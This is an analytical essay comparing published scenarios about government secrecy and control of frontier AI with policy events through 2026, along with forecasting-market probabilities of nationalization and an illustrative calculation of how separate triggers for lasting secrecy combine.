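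The plan would make frontier AI much less secret between the two governments. Each would let the other's auditors inspect the data centers that hold its AI chips, and the team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries would follow the same rising limit on AI capabilities, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. The data centers would be heavily guarded, so rival governments might know more about a model than the public did. More than 100 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, together put the chance of a US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030 at 5 percent.

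### What came early and what has not come

The scenarios were more accurate about the direction of events than about their timing. Several restrictions came months earlier than in *AI 2027*. As far as anyone outside government knows, the theft that precedes the clearances in that scenario has not happened.

| Forecast | Expected | By December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company withholds its best model (AI Futures Project) | January 2027 | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners in April | Early |
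| Officials step in over hacking ability (AI Futures Project) | February 2027 | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from two models in June | Early, by another method |
| China steals an American model's weights (Dean) | Early 2027 | No known theft; many accusations of distillation | Not yet due; another form so far |
| Employees need clearances (AI Futures Project) | May 2027 | The NSA proposed them for code-breaking work | Early, but narrower and only proposed |
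| China starts to merge its AI research under the state (AI Futures Project) | Mid-2026 | Travel limits and draft export rules; companies still release their own models | Another form |
| Officials help run a leading company (AI Futures Project) | October 2027 | A voluntary accord and a federal task force | Not yet due |
| American labs join a government project (Situational Awareness) | Late 2026 to 2028 | No project announced | Not yet due |

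The restrictions that came earlier than the scenarios predicted needed only a company's decision or a letter from one department. Merging companies or building a secure site takes money, legislation and the agreement of many people, and none of that has happened. If this pattern continues, forecasters should expect small restrictions to come sooner than the scenarios suggest and a national project to come later.

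In *AI 2027*, Britain's AI Security Institute is kept uninformed, but in 2026 the institute tested leading American models and published the results. China behaved roughly as Dean expected. He thought it would keep sharing algorithms openly until it had nearly caught up, because it would have little worth hiding before then. Chinese companies did keep releasing models, though Beijing restricted researchers' travel earlier than his argument suggested.

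### Hacking and cryptography

Alexander came closest to predicting what would prompt the first American restrictions. In April 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he wrote that "AI will scare people with hacking before it scares people with bioterrorism". He reasoned that AI was improving especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected intense pressure on governments to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare. He thought they would control AI companies much as they control uranium miners, without fully nationalizing them.

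The June directive fits Alexander's forecast well, because officials acted over AI's hacking ability and used export controls, which they already apply to dangerous goods. He was less accurate about open-source models. He expected governments to restrict them, but Washington's framework reportedly leaves them out. He also assumed that they would trail the leading companies' models by a year or two, but the measured gap in hacking ability is about six months.

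In July 2026 Alexander wrote that *AI 2027* had predicted "something like the fight over Fable", and cited his 2025 passage as support. The passage supports that claim in general terms, but it includes no date, no ban based on nationality and no dispute over a model's safeguards.

The cryptographic findings fit none of the triggers these writers described. In *AI 2027*, officials care about a model's hacking because it can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders respond. That danger comes from using the model, whereas knowledge of the cryptographic findings is dangerous in itself. Aschenbrenner retold the story of physicists who withheld their results on fission, but he used it to argue for guarding the methods that produce AI. He didn't compare the fission results to a dangerous result that an AI system might find in another field.

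### Probabilities for government control

Forecasting websites have asked about government control of AI. Manifold, where people bet play money, has hosted *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* asks whether that group will be part of a nationalized organization. At a workshop run by the think tank IAPS and described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, forecasters and subject experts estimated who would first build a highly advanced system that the workshop called AIR-10.

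| Event | Probability | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 37% | 67 Manifold traders, November 2024 |
| The developer of the first AGI is part of a nationalized organization | 12% | 69 Metaculus forecasters, December 2024 |
| "Soft" nationalization of xAI by 1 January 2030 | 56% | Manifold traders, September 2025 |
| "Hard" nationalization of xAI by the same date | 30% | Manifold traders, September 2025 |
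| "Hard" nationalization of Google DeepMind by the same date | 19% | Manifold traders, September 2025 |
| A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if it is first developed in the US by 2035 | 34% | IAPS workshop |

These figures differ partly because the questions differ. The OpenAI market counts only cases where the government has "dominant" managerial authority over the company or its main technologies, so a strict security contract would probably not qualify. The Metaculus question covers the first AGI whenever it arrives, and the IAPS figure assumes that Americans build the system first.

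Workshop participants divided the 34 percent among five ways a government might take charge. They gave 14 points to a government-led consortium, nine to a single private contractor, four each to a government laboratory and a nationalized company, and three to legal compulsion of a private company. About two-thirds of the probability therefore went to arrangements like those Aschenbrenner described, in which companies work with the government by agreement. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent.

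Long horizons can also make a risk look larger than it is in any one year. A 37 percent chance between November 2024 and the start of 2030 is about 9 percent a year if the risk stays constant. The market's chart shows a 15-point rise when Aschenbrenner published his essay, which contained new arguments but no new government action. This suggests that traders had little firm evidence to go on. All the dated forecasts in the table predate Mythos and the June directive.

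None of these questions is about whether a government will classify AI research or restrict what researchers publish. Metaculus has hosted one that comes closer, on whether the US government will require security clearances for the people leading research on the top models at companies such as OpenAI. The clearances that the NSA proposed in December 2026 might not settle that question, because they would cover sensitive code-breaking work rather than frontier research in general. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 75 percent chance that a company would release a frontier model in 2029 without outside evaluations, which suggests that they did not expect strict testing requirements before release by then.

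### How good forecasters have been

Forecasters have a mixed record on AI, and most of it concerns technology. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, did about as badly as the general public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

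An earlier review of a shorter period, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found instead that forecasters had overestimated progress, though its author did not think they should change their views much as a result. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. Someone who believes in rapid progress may likewise expect both an early crisis and an early government response, so such people can agree without having separate evidence about politics.

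Todd's findings are a reason to expect some triggers sooner than superforecasters do, because faster progress means a model could find a dangerous result or carry out a serious attack earlier. The findings are much weaker evidence about whether officials would respond with secrecy. Dubach found that Aschenbrenner had been right about technology more often than about politics, and Admiral Inman's 1982 forecast of restrictive laws was also wrong. At the IAPS workshop, the subject experts put the chance of a government-led project at 40 percent and the forecasters put it at 28 percent. Todd's scoring is only a slight reason to prefer the experts' estimate, because this question is mostly about what governments will do.

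### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show how the chances of secrecy from separate triggers combine. The inputs below are illustrative guesses, not anyone's forecast. The third column gives the chance that each trigger, if it happens, leads to lasting secrecy.

| Trigger | Chance in a year | Chance it causes lasting secrecy | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model | 20% | 30% | 6% |
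| New public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| A leap by a rival state | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| A disaster caused by misuse | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| A discovery too dangerous to publish | 50% | 20% | 10% |

If the triggers are independent, the chance that none of them causes lasting secrecy in a year is 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.955 × 0.90, or about 0.75. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 25 percent. At that rate, the chance over three years would be about 58 percent.

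Dangerous discoveries contribute most to the yearly total, and their effect is especially uncertain because the restrictions on cryptography are only months old. If such a discovery had a 10 percent chance of causing lasting secrecy instead of 20 percent, the total would fall to 21 percent. If it had a 40 percent chance, the total would rise to about 33 percent. Two of the six historical episodes ended in lasting secrecy, which is consistent with every figure in the third column and with much higher ones, so history does little to narrow these estimates.

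The triggers are probably linked. Faster research makes a theft more valuable, and a stolen model makes an attack more likely. Suppose half of all years are tense, the other half are calm, and every trigger is three times as likely in a tense year as in a calm one, with the averages in the table unchanged. The chance of lasting secrecy is then about 36 percent in a tense year and 13 percent in a calm one. The average is still about 25 percent, because several triggers in the same year can start only one shift.

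Links between triggers matter more if a crisis also changes how officials react. If each trigger were twice as likely to cause secrecy in a tense year, the chance of secrecy in such a year would rise to 61 percent, and the average over all years would rise to 37 percent. A change in how officials react seems realistic, since Mythos had already alarmed them before the Amazon report on Fable 5. A forecaster who studied each trigger separately would miss this effect.

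The definition of secrecy changes the answer at least as much. If a looser definition counted any new government limit that lasted six months, and this doubled each figure in the third column, the yearly chance would be about 45 percent. If a stricter definition counted only the classification of private AI research, and this halved those figures, the chance would be about 13 percent. If secret rules for reviewing models counted, the shift would already have happened, because the classified threshold and the unpublished framework of 2026 meet that definition.
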